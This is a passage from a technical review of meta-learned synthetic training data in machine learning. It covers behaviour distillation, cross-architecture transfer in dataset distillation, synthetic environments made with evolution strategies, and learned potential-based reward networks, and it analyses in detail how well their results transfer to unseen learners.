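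The researchers also tested whether a generator depends on the training length used in the search. They optimised one for learners that took 16 steps, then trained new learners for longer, and accuracy kept rising. The generator could produce new images for every step and labelled each with its intended class, so longer training probably added information instead of revealing that the target was wrong.

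Such and colleagues tested the method in a small experiment on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The generator produced states paired with target outputs for the policy. After a single gradient step on 512 of these pairs, a new policy kept the pole up for about 190 of 200 frames. Every policy had the same architecture. Such and colleagues also suggested that a generator could simulate a whole world of states and rewards, which Ferreira and colleagues later did with their synthetic environments.

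### Behaviour distillation

Lupu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Distillation*, compared fixed and random starts in reinforcement learning. Their synthetic dataset is a short list of states, each paired with an action. The inner loop trains a policy to reproduce those actions by supervised learning, and the policy's return on the real task is the designer's score. An evolution strategy changes the states and, in tasks with continuous actions, the actions too. The method needs no expert recordings. Two pairs are enough for CartPole: go left if the pole leans left, and go right if it leans right.

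The fixed version, HaDES-F, starts the policy from the same initial weights throughout the search. The random version, HaDES-R, draws two new sets of initial weights in every generation. Everything else about the inner learner stays the same, including its width of 512 units, its learning rate and the length of its training. Lupu and colleagues predicted that the fixed version would earn higher returns and that the random version would work better with new policies.

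The first prediction held in eight simulated movement tasks, each with a dataset of 64 pairs. HaDES-F earned the highest returns in all eight. In six of them, HaDES-R matched or beat a baseline that evolves the policy's weights directly. In four simplified Atari games with 16 pairs each, HaDES-F beat the baseline in one and matched it in two.

In the humanoid stand-up task, the search found a glitch in the collision physics that throws the body into the air and earns an extremely high return. Redrawing the initial weights does not steer the search away from this glitch, because the glitch is in the simulator that produces the designer's score.

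To test the second prediction, the researchers trained new policies on the finished datasets without further contact with the task. They trained 50 policies at each of seven network widths, from 32 to about 2,000 units, with learning rates spread over three orders of magnitude and between 100 and 500 passes through the data. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, policies trained on the HaDES-R dataset did much better at every width than those trained on the HaDES-F dataset, and the same was generally true in the other tasks.

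This is the clearest evidence so far that making synthetic data with random initial weights also helps the data work when the learner changes in other ways. The outer loop varied only the initial weights, yet the advantage extended to new widths and training settings. The two-weight example suggests that this happens because data that work from many starting points have to specify the target rather than just a route to it.

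However, the comparison covers only the better half of the policies, because Lupu and colleagues discarded the 25 with the lowest returns for each width and dataset. The discarded half probably included most of the policies whose learning rates did not suit the data. The researchers report anecdotally that when the inner learning rate is low, the evolution strategy seems to compensate by making the numbers in the dataset larger. Randomizing the initial weights does not remove this dependence on the learning rate, just as it left the steepness k tied to the step size s. Lupu and colleagues expect that varying architectures and training settings during the search would improve transfer further, but they did not test this.

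### What a new architecture costs

Image researchers have measured transfer between architectures more often. They usually distill images with a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters, and then train other networks on the distilled images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* that distilled images are biased towards the network that produced them.

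*Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists results for several older methods on CIFAR10 with 100 synthetic images. One of them, trajectory matching, adjusts the images until a network trained on them passes through nearly the same weights as one trained on real data. Training on its images gave 64.3% accuracy with the small convolutional network, but only 50.3% with VGG11, 46.4% with ResNet-18 and 34.2% with AlexNet, which are also convolutional. Wang and colleagues reached 54.0% with the same number of images and known starting weights, though they used a different network. Better methods have therefore more than made up for the accuracy originally lost by using random starting weights, but changing the architecture can still lower accuracy by 30 points.

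Part of such a drop may have nothing to do with overfitting, because some architectures learn badly from any 100 images. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) tested two vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another instead of scanning it with filters. Their accuracy fell by more than 40% when they were trained on images made with convolutional networks, with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection. The paper links the drop to transformers' known difficulty with small datasets.

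A fairer measure compares each architecture's accuracy after training on the synthetic images with its accuracy after training on the full real dataset. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2025) report both figures in *FADRM* for three ResNet networks, again with ten images per class on ImageNet-1K. They made one set of images with ResNet-18 alone and another with an ensemble of networks.

| Network trained on the images | Full real data | Made with ResNet-18 | Made with an ensemble |
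|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 50.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.8 | 54.8 | 58.1 |

With the images from ResNet-18, the three networks fall short of their full accuracy by 23.9, 24.1 and 25.0 points. The two larger networks lose barely more than ResNet-18, so there is little sign of overfitting within this family. The ensemble helps ResNet-18 by 2.5 points and the others by 3.0 and 3.3. Most of the gain therefore comes from generally better images, and at most a small part from better transfer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the gain is 9 to 11 points with one image per class but well under one point with 50.

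*PRISM* (Moser, Sarode and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to draw networks from a pool. Like Cui and colleagues' method, it does not train inner learners during the search. It adjusts each image until networks already trained on real data, called teachers, classify it correctly and its statistics in those networks resemble those of real images. A ResNet-18 trained on a synthetic dataset about as large as ImageNet-1K reached 17.9% accuracy when all images shared one teacher. Accuracy was 18.3% with a new teacher drawn at every step, and 32.4% with one teacher drawn per image and kept. Using different teachers for the class and the statistics, with four for the statistics, raised it to 39.1%, compared with 70.0% for real images.

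Redrawing the teacher at every step resembles the rotation of inner learners, and it pushes every image towards the same compromise between teachers. Using one teacher per image makes the images differ from each other, and Moser and colleagues credit this diversity for the improvement. ResNet-18 belonged to their main pool, so the test provides little evidence about unseen architectures. They left out transformers and other new designs because, they argue, the pool is already varied. Testing on those networks would show whether variety in the pool helps outside it. Drawing from a pool can also make it harder for the search to converge, so *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* favours one main model.

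Some recent methods use a single architecture to make the data and lose very little accuracy when another architecture trains on it. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) produces images with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. With 100 images per class on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 87.7% for every pairing of architectures it tested. However, *DIVER* (2026) describes poor transfer between architectures as a critical limitation of existing methods and tries to remove architecture-specific patterns after distillation.

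*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) treats strong transfer as a sign that images capture the task rather than the quirks of one architecture. How well this inference holds depends on the range of architectures tested. The images could depend on a property that all convolutional networks share, and a test on ten convolutional networks would not reveal it.

### Examples do not require exploration

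The effect of random initial weights should carry over to learned rewards, since a reward tuned to one starting policy can also be specific to the path that training takes from that policy. The remaining dependence on the learning rate should carry over too. The benefit of one teacher per image has no direct counterpart, because a dataset can contain different images that suit different networks, while a learner trains on a single reward function that has to suit every learner.

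The larger difference is exploration. A network trained on a fixed set of examples receives all of them, regardless of what it has learned. An inner learner with a learned reward receives rewards only for the actions it takes, so two learners can get very different experience from the same reward. For example, a learner that takes large steps may settle on the first action that earns a reward and never reach the states where the reward would have corrected its behavior. A contextual bandit, in which every episode lasts one step, comes closer to supervised training because actions don't affect later states.

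Behaviour distillation moves exploration into the outer loop, which evaluates 2,048 versions of the dataset in each of 2,000 generations on the movement tasks. The finished dataset pairs states with the actions to take, so a new policy only has to copy those actions. Good transfer with such data does not imply that a learned reward would transfer equally well, because agents trained on the reward still have to find the right actions.

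Exploration can also be an advantage of training with a reward. A policy that has copied 64 actions gets no feedback when it drifts into a state unlike those it was trained on, and one error can lead to the next. A learner in the real environment keeps receiving rewards in the states it reaches, so a good reward can correct mistakes that did not occur in the outer loop.

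## Synthetic environments trained with varied hyperparameters

A learner in a synthetic environment has to explore, as it does with a learned reward, but a neural network generates everything the learner encounters. Ferreira, Nierhoff and Hutter built such environments for two small control tasks in *Learning Synthetic Environments for Reinforcement Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2021), and Ferreira and colleagues extended the work in 2022. Both papers compare environments trained with one set of DDQN hyperparameters to environments trained with many.

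The two tasks are CartPole and Acrobot. A CartPole episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the agent earns 1 for each step until the pole falls. In Acrobot, the agent must swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line and loses 1 for every step this takes, up to 500 steps. Ferreira and colleagues count CartPole as solved at an average return of 195 and Acrobot at −100.

### How the outer loop changes the environment

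The outer loop uses natural evolution strategies. In each round, it makes 16 noisy candidates, trains a new DDQN agent in each for at most 1,000 episodes and scores the agents on the real task. It then converts the scores into weights Fᵢ and updates the environment's parameters ψ:

ψ ← ψ + (α / 16σ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the random noise that produced candidate i, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and α is the step size.

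The update moves the environment ψ furthest in the directions that produced the best agents. In the 2022 paper, a candidate counts only if it scores better than the unchanged ψ, and the successful candidates share a total weight of 1 in proportion to their improvement. If only two candidates beat ψ, by 10 and 30 points, they get weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The researchers ran 200 rounds, although about 50 were often enough, and they suspect that the later rounds on Acrobot overfitted.

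The environment also influences how long each agent trains, because Ferreira and colleagues stop an agent once its synthetic return levels off. They treat the return as level when its average over the latest ten episodes is within 1% of its average over a window twice as long. The outer loop could therefore favour an environment whose returns level off just as a typical agent reaches a good policy, even if further training would spoil that policy. This would be the same kind of exploit as the dependence on two steps in the earlier illustration. The experiments could not detect it because every learner in the search and in the tests followed the same stopping rule.

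### Fixed against varied hyperparameters

In the varied condition, the researchers drew four DDQN hyperparameters at random before training each agent, the first three on a logarithmic scale.

| Hyperparameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00033 to 0.003 |
| Batch size | 42 to 384 |
| Units per hidden layer | 42 to 384 |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 3 |

In the fixed condition, every agent had the same hyperparameters. Agents in both conditions started from new random weights, so the comparison measures the effect of varying the hyperparameters as well as the initial weights, rather than the initial weights alone.

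For CartPole, the researchers made 40 environments in each condition. They then trained ten new DDQN agents in every environment, with hyperparameters drawn from the ranges in the table, and ran each agent for ten episodes on the real task. This gave 4,000 returns per condition. For comparison, they trained another 400 agents directly on the real task, with hyperparameters drawn the same way.

Agents trained in the fixed-condition environments performed clearly worst, which Ferreira and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In the varied condition, agents consistently reached high returns and needed 6,818 training steps on average, compared with 16,887 on the real task.

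Ferreira and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all 80 environments could train agents to solve CartPole, so each had worked with the kind of learner used to make it. The fixed-condition environments did badly only when the hyperparameters changed, as one would expect if they relied on learner-specific exploits. The result also shows that random starting weights don't prevent this kind of overfitting. Consistent with this, Lupu and colleagues saw signs that some dependence on the learning rate remained.

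The strength of this evidence depends on the fixed settings, which the two papers report differently. In 2021, the researchers wrote that they used their default settings: a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 128 and two layers of 128 units. These lie in the middle of the ranges, so the environments failed with learners that differed from the original by at most a factor of about three in each of these settings. In 2022, they wrote that the settings came from a preliminary optimisation. For CartPole, these were a learning rate of 0.0003, a batch size of 199 and one layer of 57 units.

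That learning rate is just below the range used in the tests, so if the 2022 account is right, every test agent had a higher one, some about ten times as high. A fixed learner from the middle of the range might then have produced environments that worked for a wider range of agents. The papers also pool the results over all four hyperparameters, so they don't show whether the failures came mainly from learning rate, batch size or network size.

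The varied condition had an advantage because its test matched its search, a limit that Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The learning rates span only a factor of nine, whereas those in Lupu and colleagues' tests spanned a factor of a thousand. The good result therefore supports the modest claim that an outer loop can make an environment suit the learners it samples.

The tests did include a few small changes that the search had not covered. After the search, the researchers set the remaining DDQN hyperparameters to default values to see whether the environments would work without tuning. In the 2022 paper's settings, the CartPole agents in the search used the tanh activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, while the test agents used ReLU. The test agents also reduced their random exploration faster. The varied environments still worked, so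 they did not depend on those choices.

Neither paper reports how the varied environments compared with environments made for the fixed learner alone when both were used with that learner's exact settings. Making the environments work for more learners may have lowered the fixed learner's score, as it did in the two-step illustration. CartPole is a poor task for measuring this, though, because returns cannot exceed 200 and many agents come close.

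### What the step counts compare

The saving of about 60% in training steps was measured with different stopping rules for the two groups of agents. Agents in a synthetic environment stop when their synthetic return levels off. Agents on the real task stop when they average at least the solved score over ten test episodes, or after 1,000 episodes. A few agents with unsuitable hyperparameters can therefore train for a very long time on the real task and considerably raise the average number of steps. Part of the saving may come from avoiding these long failures rather than from faster learning by a typical agent.

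The comparison favours the real task in another respect, because agents there stop training based on their true scores. A new agent in a finished synthetic environment trains without any contact with the real task, but searching for the environment uses more real experience than training a single agent directly. The environment therefore saves real experience only if many agents train in it, so it matters whether other algorithms can use it too.

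Redrawing the hyperparameters for each candidate also makes each update in the search less reliable, since a candidate may beat the current environment only because its agent had easier settings. This luck is unrelated to the noise added to the environment, so it doesn't push the weights in any particular direction. Giving all 16 candidates the same hyperparameters in a given round would make the comparison fairer, though each update would then suit just one setting. The 2022 paper says in one place that the settings change after each round, and in another that they change before each agent's training.

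### From DDQN to Dueling DDQN and TD3

The researchers next trained Dueling DDQN and TD3 agents in the environments they had made with DDQN. They adapted TD3 to these tasks by giving it a policy output that approximates a choice between discrete actions and lets gradients pass through. The table shows average training steps for environments from the varied condition.

| Task | Algorithm | Environments | Steps, synthetic | Steps, real task | Saving |
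|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DDQN | All 40 | 6,818 | 16,887 | 60% |
| CartPole | Dueling DDQN | All 40 | 6,781 | 12,745 | 47% |
| CartPole | TD3 | Five chosen | 6,287 | 17,874 | 65% |
| Acrobot | Dueling DDQN | All 40 | 18,376 | 29,531 | 38% |
| Acrobot | TD3 | Five chosen | 14,408 | 80,837 | 82% |

The synthetic environments transferred well to Dueling DDQN, whose network structure the search had not included. On CartPole, agents trained on them also earned higher returns than agents trained on the real task, and environments trained with fixed hyperparameters again did worse than those trained with varied ones. On Acrobot, the average return was −111, just short of solved but substantially better than after training on the real task.

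TD3 did much worse. Ferreira and colleagues found only "limited transferability" over all 40 CartPole environments, although some environments trained TD3 agents reliably. To find these, they trained 1,000 TD3 agents in each environment, tested them on the real task and picked five environments with high returns. Agents trained in those five averaged 187 on CartPole, against 152 for TD3 agents trained on the real task.

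The researchers chose these five environments for their TD3 results and then reported those results, so the average is bound to be better than for all 40. They tested a thousand agents per environment, so chance probably played little part in the choice, and the five most likely do suit TD3. But someone who makes a new environment with DDQN cannot expect it to suit TD3 as well, and would have to train TD3 agents on it and test them on the real task to find out.

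Choosing environments this way also means that TD3 is no longer an unseen learner. The 40 searches used only DDQN, but the final selection used TD3's scores on the real task, just as an outer loop does. A fair test of transfer would choose the five environments by their DDQN scores and then report how TD3 did in them, or choose them by their TD3 scores and then test a third algorithm.

The TD3 results on Acrobot are weaker still. Many runs failed, and the average return was −343. If every run had ended at either −100 or −500, about six in ten would have failed. The 82% reduction in training steps means little here, since an agent that has learned nothing can also plateau and stop early. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that unsuitable hyperparameters may be part of the cause, because they reused settings found for CartPole.

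### Why some environments suited TD3

All the environments came from the same kind of search with the same learner population, but only some trained TD3 agents well. Ferreira and colleagues noted in 2021 that the ones that suited TD3 tended to do so consistently. The designer's score did not distinguish these from the rest because all the environments trained DDQN agents well. Drawing more DDQN hyperparameters from the same ranges would not necessarily help, since the environments may differ in a way that matters only to actor-critic algorithms.

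The researchers attributed the weak transfer to differences in how actor-critic algorithms learn, but did not identify a mechanism. The stopping rule may be one cause. A DDQN agent's behaviour can change as soon as its value estimates do, whereas TD3 updates its policy less often and depends on its critics learning something useful first. If TD3's synthetic return stays flat in the meantime, the rule may end training too soon.

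In the 2021 paper, the number of training episodes varied much less among TD3 agents trained in the synthetic environments than among those trained on the real task, with standard deviations of 14 and 198. Ferreira and colleagues took this to mean that training was efficient whenever it succeeded, but stopping unsuccessful agents early would also reduce the variation. Training the TD3 agents for a fixed, longer time would help distinguish between the two explanations.

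They also proposed varying the type of agent during the search, in addition to its hyperparameters and random seed, but did not do this in the 2022 paper. Liesen, Lu and colleagues (2024) later also drew the algorithm at random in *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments*.

### How well did the environments transfer?

Later descriptions of these results differ. Liesen and colleagues write in their abstract that the original approach produced environments that "did not transfer to unseen RL algorithms", but later in the paper they write only that Ferreira and colleagues reported "limited transfer to agents not used in the inner loop". The abstract of the 2022 paper describes the environments as able to transfer to unseen agents and does not mention the difficulties with TD3. Ferreira repeats the positive version in *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining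 and Finetuning*, a dissertation defended in 2025.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an unseen algorithm. Dueling DDQN has its own name and network structure. If that makes it an unseen algorithm, the statement in Liesen and colleagues' abstract is too strong, because transfer to Dueling DDQN clearly succeeded. If "algorithm" means a different learning rule, TD3 is the only test, and the statement is nearly true of a typical environment, although a few environments trained TD3 well. The abstract of the 2021 paper gives the most accurate summary, with very good transfer to Dueling DDQN and limited transfer to TD3.

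Liesen and colleagues rebuilt the earlier type of environment with their own software, using more candidates and more test episodes. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, no agent reached the goal. They used these runs to compare environment designs, not to test whether a DDQN-trained environment works for other algorithms, so the runs add no new evidence about how well the 2022 environments transferred.

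### Shifted states and denser rewards

To see how the environments train agents so quickly, Ferreira and colleagues picked one environment at random for each task and trained ten DDQN agents in it. They compared the states and rewards from training with those from ten test episodes per agent on the real task. The agents solved both tasks, with average returns of 199.3 on CartPole and −91.6 on Acrobot, although many states in the tests had been rare or absent in training.

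Some state variables had a narrower spread in the synthetic environments than in the real ones. Large cart and joint velocities were rare, for example, which suggests that the synthetic environments kept agents near states they could control. Other variables had a wider spread, and the synthetic pole could tilt past the real task's angle limit. Real CartPole gives the same reward for every step until the pole falls, so an agent finds out only later which actions were good. The synthetic rewards took many different values, which could give the agent more information after each action.

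The differences might have arisen because the agents behaved differently in training and testing. To check, the researchers fed the states and actions from the real test episodes into the synthetic environment. Its responses mostly resembled the training data more than the real task, so the shift probably came from the synthetic environment.

Ferreira and colleagues think of the environments as guiding systems that steer agents towards relevant states. The data fit this idea, but they don't show that the shifts cause the fast learning, since the researchers did not remove a shift and retrain agents. The data also don't show which shifts would help any learner. A narrow range of velocities might make the task easier for everyone, while the size of the rewards might suit one range of learning rates. The researchers saw similar patterns with TD3, but they chose environments that trained TD3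 well for that comparison. Comparing these with the environments in which TD3 failed would have been more informative.

An accurate copy of the task can still train agents poorly. The researchers fitted five networks of the same structure to real CartPole data, to predict only the next state and reward. The mean squared error was only about 0.0000005, yet agents trained in these copies averaged a return of 15, against 191 for agents trained in the synthetic environments. The copies may have been inaccurate in states that were rare in the data. Agents also trained for fewer steps in the copies, but only because poor policies ended their episodes early, which is another reason not to treat a low step count as success.

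*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* includes a later model that is trained without inner learners to imitate environments. It trains on data from random, untrained networks and then receives 1,000 recorded steps from the task it must imitate. This process cannot adapt the model to a particular kind of learner. PPO agents trained in this model averaged 196.5 on CartPole, close to the 200 they reached on the real task, but on MountainCar they did no better than random actions.

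Training for longer sometimes made the agents worse, even on CartPole, so the researchers tested them regularly on the real task and kept the best version. The search doesn't involve learners, so it can't produce exploits tuned to them, but agents can still be misled by the model's errors. Ferreira writes that this approach loses the earlier environments' robustness to hyperparameters, yet the dissertation's abstract calls it "hyperparameter-agnostic". Every agent used PPO with default settings, so the experiments can't show which description is right.

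A network that generates both states and rewards can raise the designer's score in many ways, some of which may work only for the learners used in the search. Ferreira and colleagues found that reward networks, which take their states from the real task, were generally less prone to overfitting, and that varying the hyperparameters did not improve them.

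## Reward networks, where varied hyperparameters brought no gain

Ferreira and colleagues gave every learner in a search the same hyperparameters when training their reward networks, because they saw no improvement from varying them. The trained networks still worked for learners with other hyperparameters, unlike synthetic environments made with fixed hyperparameters.

Each network computes a number Φ(s) for every state s. The researchers turned this number into a reward in four ways. In the table, r is the task's own reward, s the state before an action and s′ the state after it.

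| Variant | Reward given to the learner |
|---|---|
| Additive potential | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Exclusive potential | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Additive non-potential | r + Φ(s′) |
| Exclusive non-potential | Φ(s′) |

The additive variants add the learned reward to the task reward, and the exclusive ones replace the task reward with it. A potential variant rewards the learner for the change in Φ, while a non-potential variant rewards it for reaching a state with a high Φ. The additive potential variant is standard potential-based reward shaping. Ferreira and colleagues added the others because a less constrained network might learn better rewards.

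### Why a potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a potential term does not change which policies are optimal. In an episode of three steps, the discounted potential terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The learner doesn't control the starting state s₀. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make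 a worse policy optimal in some environments.

Cliff Walking, one of the tasks that Ferreira and colleagues used, shows the difference. The agent crosses a 4 by 12 grid from one bottom corner to the other, with ten cliff cells in between. Each move gives a reward of -1, and entering a cliff cell gives -100 and ends the episode. As an invented example, suppose that Φ is 2 in the cell above the goal and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.8. From that cell, the agent can step down to the goal or stay in place by bumping into the outer wall forever.

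| Reward | Return for stepping to the goal | Return for staying forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | −1 | −5 |
| Additive potential | −3 | −7 |
| Additive non-potential | −1 | 5 |

The potential lowers both returns by 2, so stepping to the goal is still better. The agent receives the non-potential reward again for every bump, so the best policy is now never to finish.

The guarantee also depends on the potential of the state in which an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. An agent that starts from a state with zero potential gets 100 + 10γ for reaching the first and 1,000γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the unrewarded one whenever γ is above about 0.1. To prevent this, Grześ sets the potential to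 zero in whatever state an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts it off. Ferreira and colleagues do not mention doing this, and all four of their tasks have time limits. If their networks gave final states a non-zero potential, the guarantee does not cover their experiments.

Ferreira and colleagues found that the exclusive potential variant failed more often, and suggested that the search is harder without the real reward. The theorem gives a more specific reason. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that a potential shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant. Without the task reward, every policy's expected return is just that constant, so all policies are equally good. The variant can then teach a learner only through a non-zero potential at the end of an episode, such as a high value at the goal,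 or through temporary errors in the learner's estimates.

Ferreira suggests in *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* that potential-based reward networks might help stop language models from exploiting shortcuts in their rewards, but does not test this. A true potential would not add new shortcuts, but it would also preserve any already in the underlying reward.

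### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which a learner can take a long time to reach. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding a potential term to Q-learning has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial values in its table. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between values. The result extends to SARSA. A correctly built additive potential network for Cliff Walking therefore does no more than good initial values would.

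Wiewiora notes that if starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The learning rate α affects how long a bad starting value persists. With α = 1, the first update overwrites it completely, but with α = 0.1, about 35% of it remains after ten updates.

Even an ideal potential can fail with the wrong learner. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the true optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid. The best action then always earns 0 and every other action earns less. Q-learning agents whose values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose values started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. With low starting values, the first action an agent tries can look like an improvement even if it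 is a bad one, so the agent repeats it. With high starting values, every action turns out worse than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to try them all. An outer loop could therefore fit a potential to the starting values of its own learners, which would be a learner-specific exploit that the theorem does not rule out.

Müller and Kudenko also show that a continuous potential, the kind a neural network normally produces, sometimes gives a negative reward for progress. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to one of 100.5 gives a reward of −0.505. A learner has to look further ahead to see that the move was good.

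The proof also requires the γ in the potential term to match the learner's discount factor. If the learner's is δ instead, it gains γΦ(s) on reaching a state and loses only δΦ(s) on leaving, so each visit adds a net reward of (γ − δ)Φ(s). Ferreira and colleagues varied the discount factor of their Q-learning agents, so the guarantee would fail for most of those agents if the network's γ stayed fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a recent survey, also examines when such guarantees still hold with stored experience, learned critics and reward normalisation, some of which apply to DDQN and TD3.

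### The search and the tests

The outer loop was the same evolution strategy as for synthetic environments, but it ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. The score was different. The synthetic environments had made training faster although the search looked only at returns. With reward networks, Ferreira and colleagues asked for speed directly, and minimised

n + 100 × max(0, C_solved − C_final)

where n is the number of training steps a learner needs to solve the real task, C_solved is the return that counts as solved, and C_final is the learner's return at the end of training. They also tried maximising the return alone in two of the tasks, and this sped up training in CartPole but not in Cliff Walking.

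MountainCarContinuous is the hill-climbing task with a continuous engine force.

| Task | Solved at | Learner in the search | Unseen learner | Runs per curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | −20 | Q-learning | SARSA | 100 |
| CartPole | 195 | DDQN | Dueling DDQN | 100 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | TD3 | PPO | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,000 | TD3 | PPO | 25 |

The 100 runs came from training ten agents on each of ten reward networks, and the 25 runs from training five agents on each of five networks. Agents alternated between one training episode with the learned reward and one test episode on the real task. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the task reward alone and others with a curiosity bonus, which rewards outcomes the agent predicted badly. In Cliff Walking, they also tried a bonus for rarely taken actions.

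Ferreira and colleagues write that at least one variant sped up training significantly in every task, although in their conclusion they report similar benefits in only three of the four. The additive potential variant was a reasonable default but often did no better than the comparison agents. The additive non-potential variant never failed completely and often did better than the additive potential one, even though it lacks that variant's guarantee. Ferreira and colleagues argue that it resembles an undiscounted potential, which may suit long episodes with sparse rewards. The resemblance is loose because even an undiscounted potential subtracts Φ(s) when the agent leaves a state, which this variant never does.

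In Cliff Walking, the rewards averaged over 50 networks per variant fit these results. The additive non-potential networks marked out the shortest path to the goal. The additive potential networks rewarded moving down towards the row beside the cliff and discouraged moving back up, so the agent had less of the grid to explore. Without the task reward, the non-potential networks gave useful rewards only near the start and the goal, and the potential networks scattered high rewards almost at random.

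### Hyperparameters outside the search

Ferreira and colleagues then trained new agents with randomly drawn hyperparameters and saw no sign of overfitting in any task. The table compares the sampling ranges with the settings listed for the search.

| Learner | Hyperparameter | In the search | In the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learning rate | 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Q-learning | Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1 |
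| DDQN | Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.000083 to 0.00075 |
| DDQN | Batch size | 192 | 11 to 96 |
| DDQN | Units per hidden layer | 64 | 21 to 192 |
| DDQN | Hidden layers | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| TD3 | Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| TD3 | Batch size | 192 | 85 to 768 |
| TD3 | Units per hidden layer | 128 | 42 to 384 |
| TD3 | Hidden layers | 2 | 1 to 3 |

Every DDQN agent had a learning rate at most a quarter of the one used in the search and a batch at most half as large. Every TD3 agent had a learning rate at most a third of the one used in the search. The reward networks therefore worked with settings far from the only ones they had been trained with.

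However, the reward network tests lowered the learning rates, which is easier on a learner than raising them. A lower rate mostly slows a learner down, while a higher one can make it unstable. The 2022 paper reports that the rates were raised in tests of the CartPole synthetic environments made with fixed hyperparameters. This difference may explain part of the contrast between reward networks and synthetic environments.

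The hyperparameter ranges can also make a learned reward look better than it is. The shortest path in Cliff Walking takes 13 moves. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.1, the discounted return from taking that path differs from the return from never reaching the goal by about one part in ten trillion, so the task reward gives the agent almost no incentive to head for the goal. A learned reward that gives credit for short-term progress can help such an agent a great deal, which raises the average advantage over agents trained on the task reward.

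The only evidence that varied hyperparameters brought no gain is one sentence, without figures. There may have been little overfitting to remove. But variation also makes the score noisier, as it did for synthetic environments, and a score that counts training steps is especially sensitive to a learner's settings. Each learner also had only one test episode in the search, compared with ten for synthetic environments. The variation might therefore have made the rewards more robust but the search worse, with no net improvement.

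### Unseen learners that improved and then got worse

The reward networks could also train the unseen algorithms efficiently. The two additive variants sped up training significantly in Cliff Walking and CartPole and moderately in MountainCarContinuous, and in HalfCheetah the PPO agents ended with higher returns. None of these tests transferred rewards from a value-learning algorithm to an actor-critic one, which was the hardest transfer for synthetic environments. Zheng and colleagues had tested the opposite transfer, from actor-critic learners to Q-learning, but only in a small grid world.

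With some variants, the unseen learners first learned good policies in Cliff Walking and CartPole and then got worse. Ferreira and colleagues could not explain this. They recommend stopping early, which is practical here because the real task is available during training, so a designer can test the agent as it learns.

The score may be partly responsible, because it counts the steps a learner needs to solve the task, so a reward that keeps working afterwards gains little advantage. This would be a version of the two-step exploit from the earlier illustration, with "until solved" as the training budget. The learners used in the search could have the same problem if they trained for long enough.

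The non-potential variants could cause such a decline. In the invented Cliff Walking example, an agent would first learn to approach the goal, because the cell above it gives a high reward, and might often step into the goal by accident. Once it learned how much reward it could collect by staying in that cell, it would stop entering the goal. Its test return would then fall from −13 to −50, the lowest possible without entering the cliff, since episodes last at most 50 moves.

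SARSA's settings may also have contributed. The search used Q-learning agents that acted at random 1% of the time, while the SARSA agents did so 10% of the time and had a learning rate of 1. Suppose a SARSA agent is walking along the edge and its next action, chosen at random, takes it over the cliff. If its estimate for that action is already −100, the update sets the value of the previous move, which was a good one, to −1 + 0.8 × (−100) = −81, before any learned reward is added. Q-learning avoids this because it uses the value of the best next action. A reward that keeps agents beside the cliff would therefore suit the Q-learning agents in the search much better than these SARSA agents.

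If the score or the looping reward is the cause, Q-learning agents should also get worse with longer training. If SARSA's settings are the cause, a lower learning rate should help. None of these causes would explain the decline in CartPole with Dueling DDQN, which has the same learning rule as the DDQN agents in the search.

### HalfCheetah agents that stopped at the threshold

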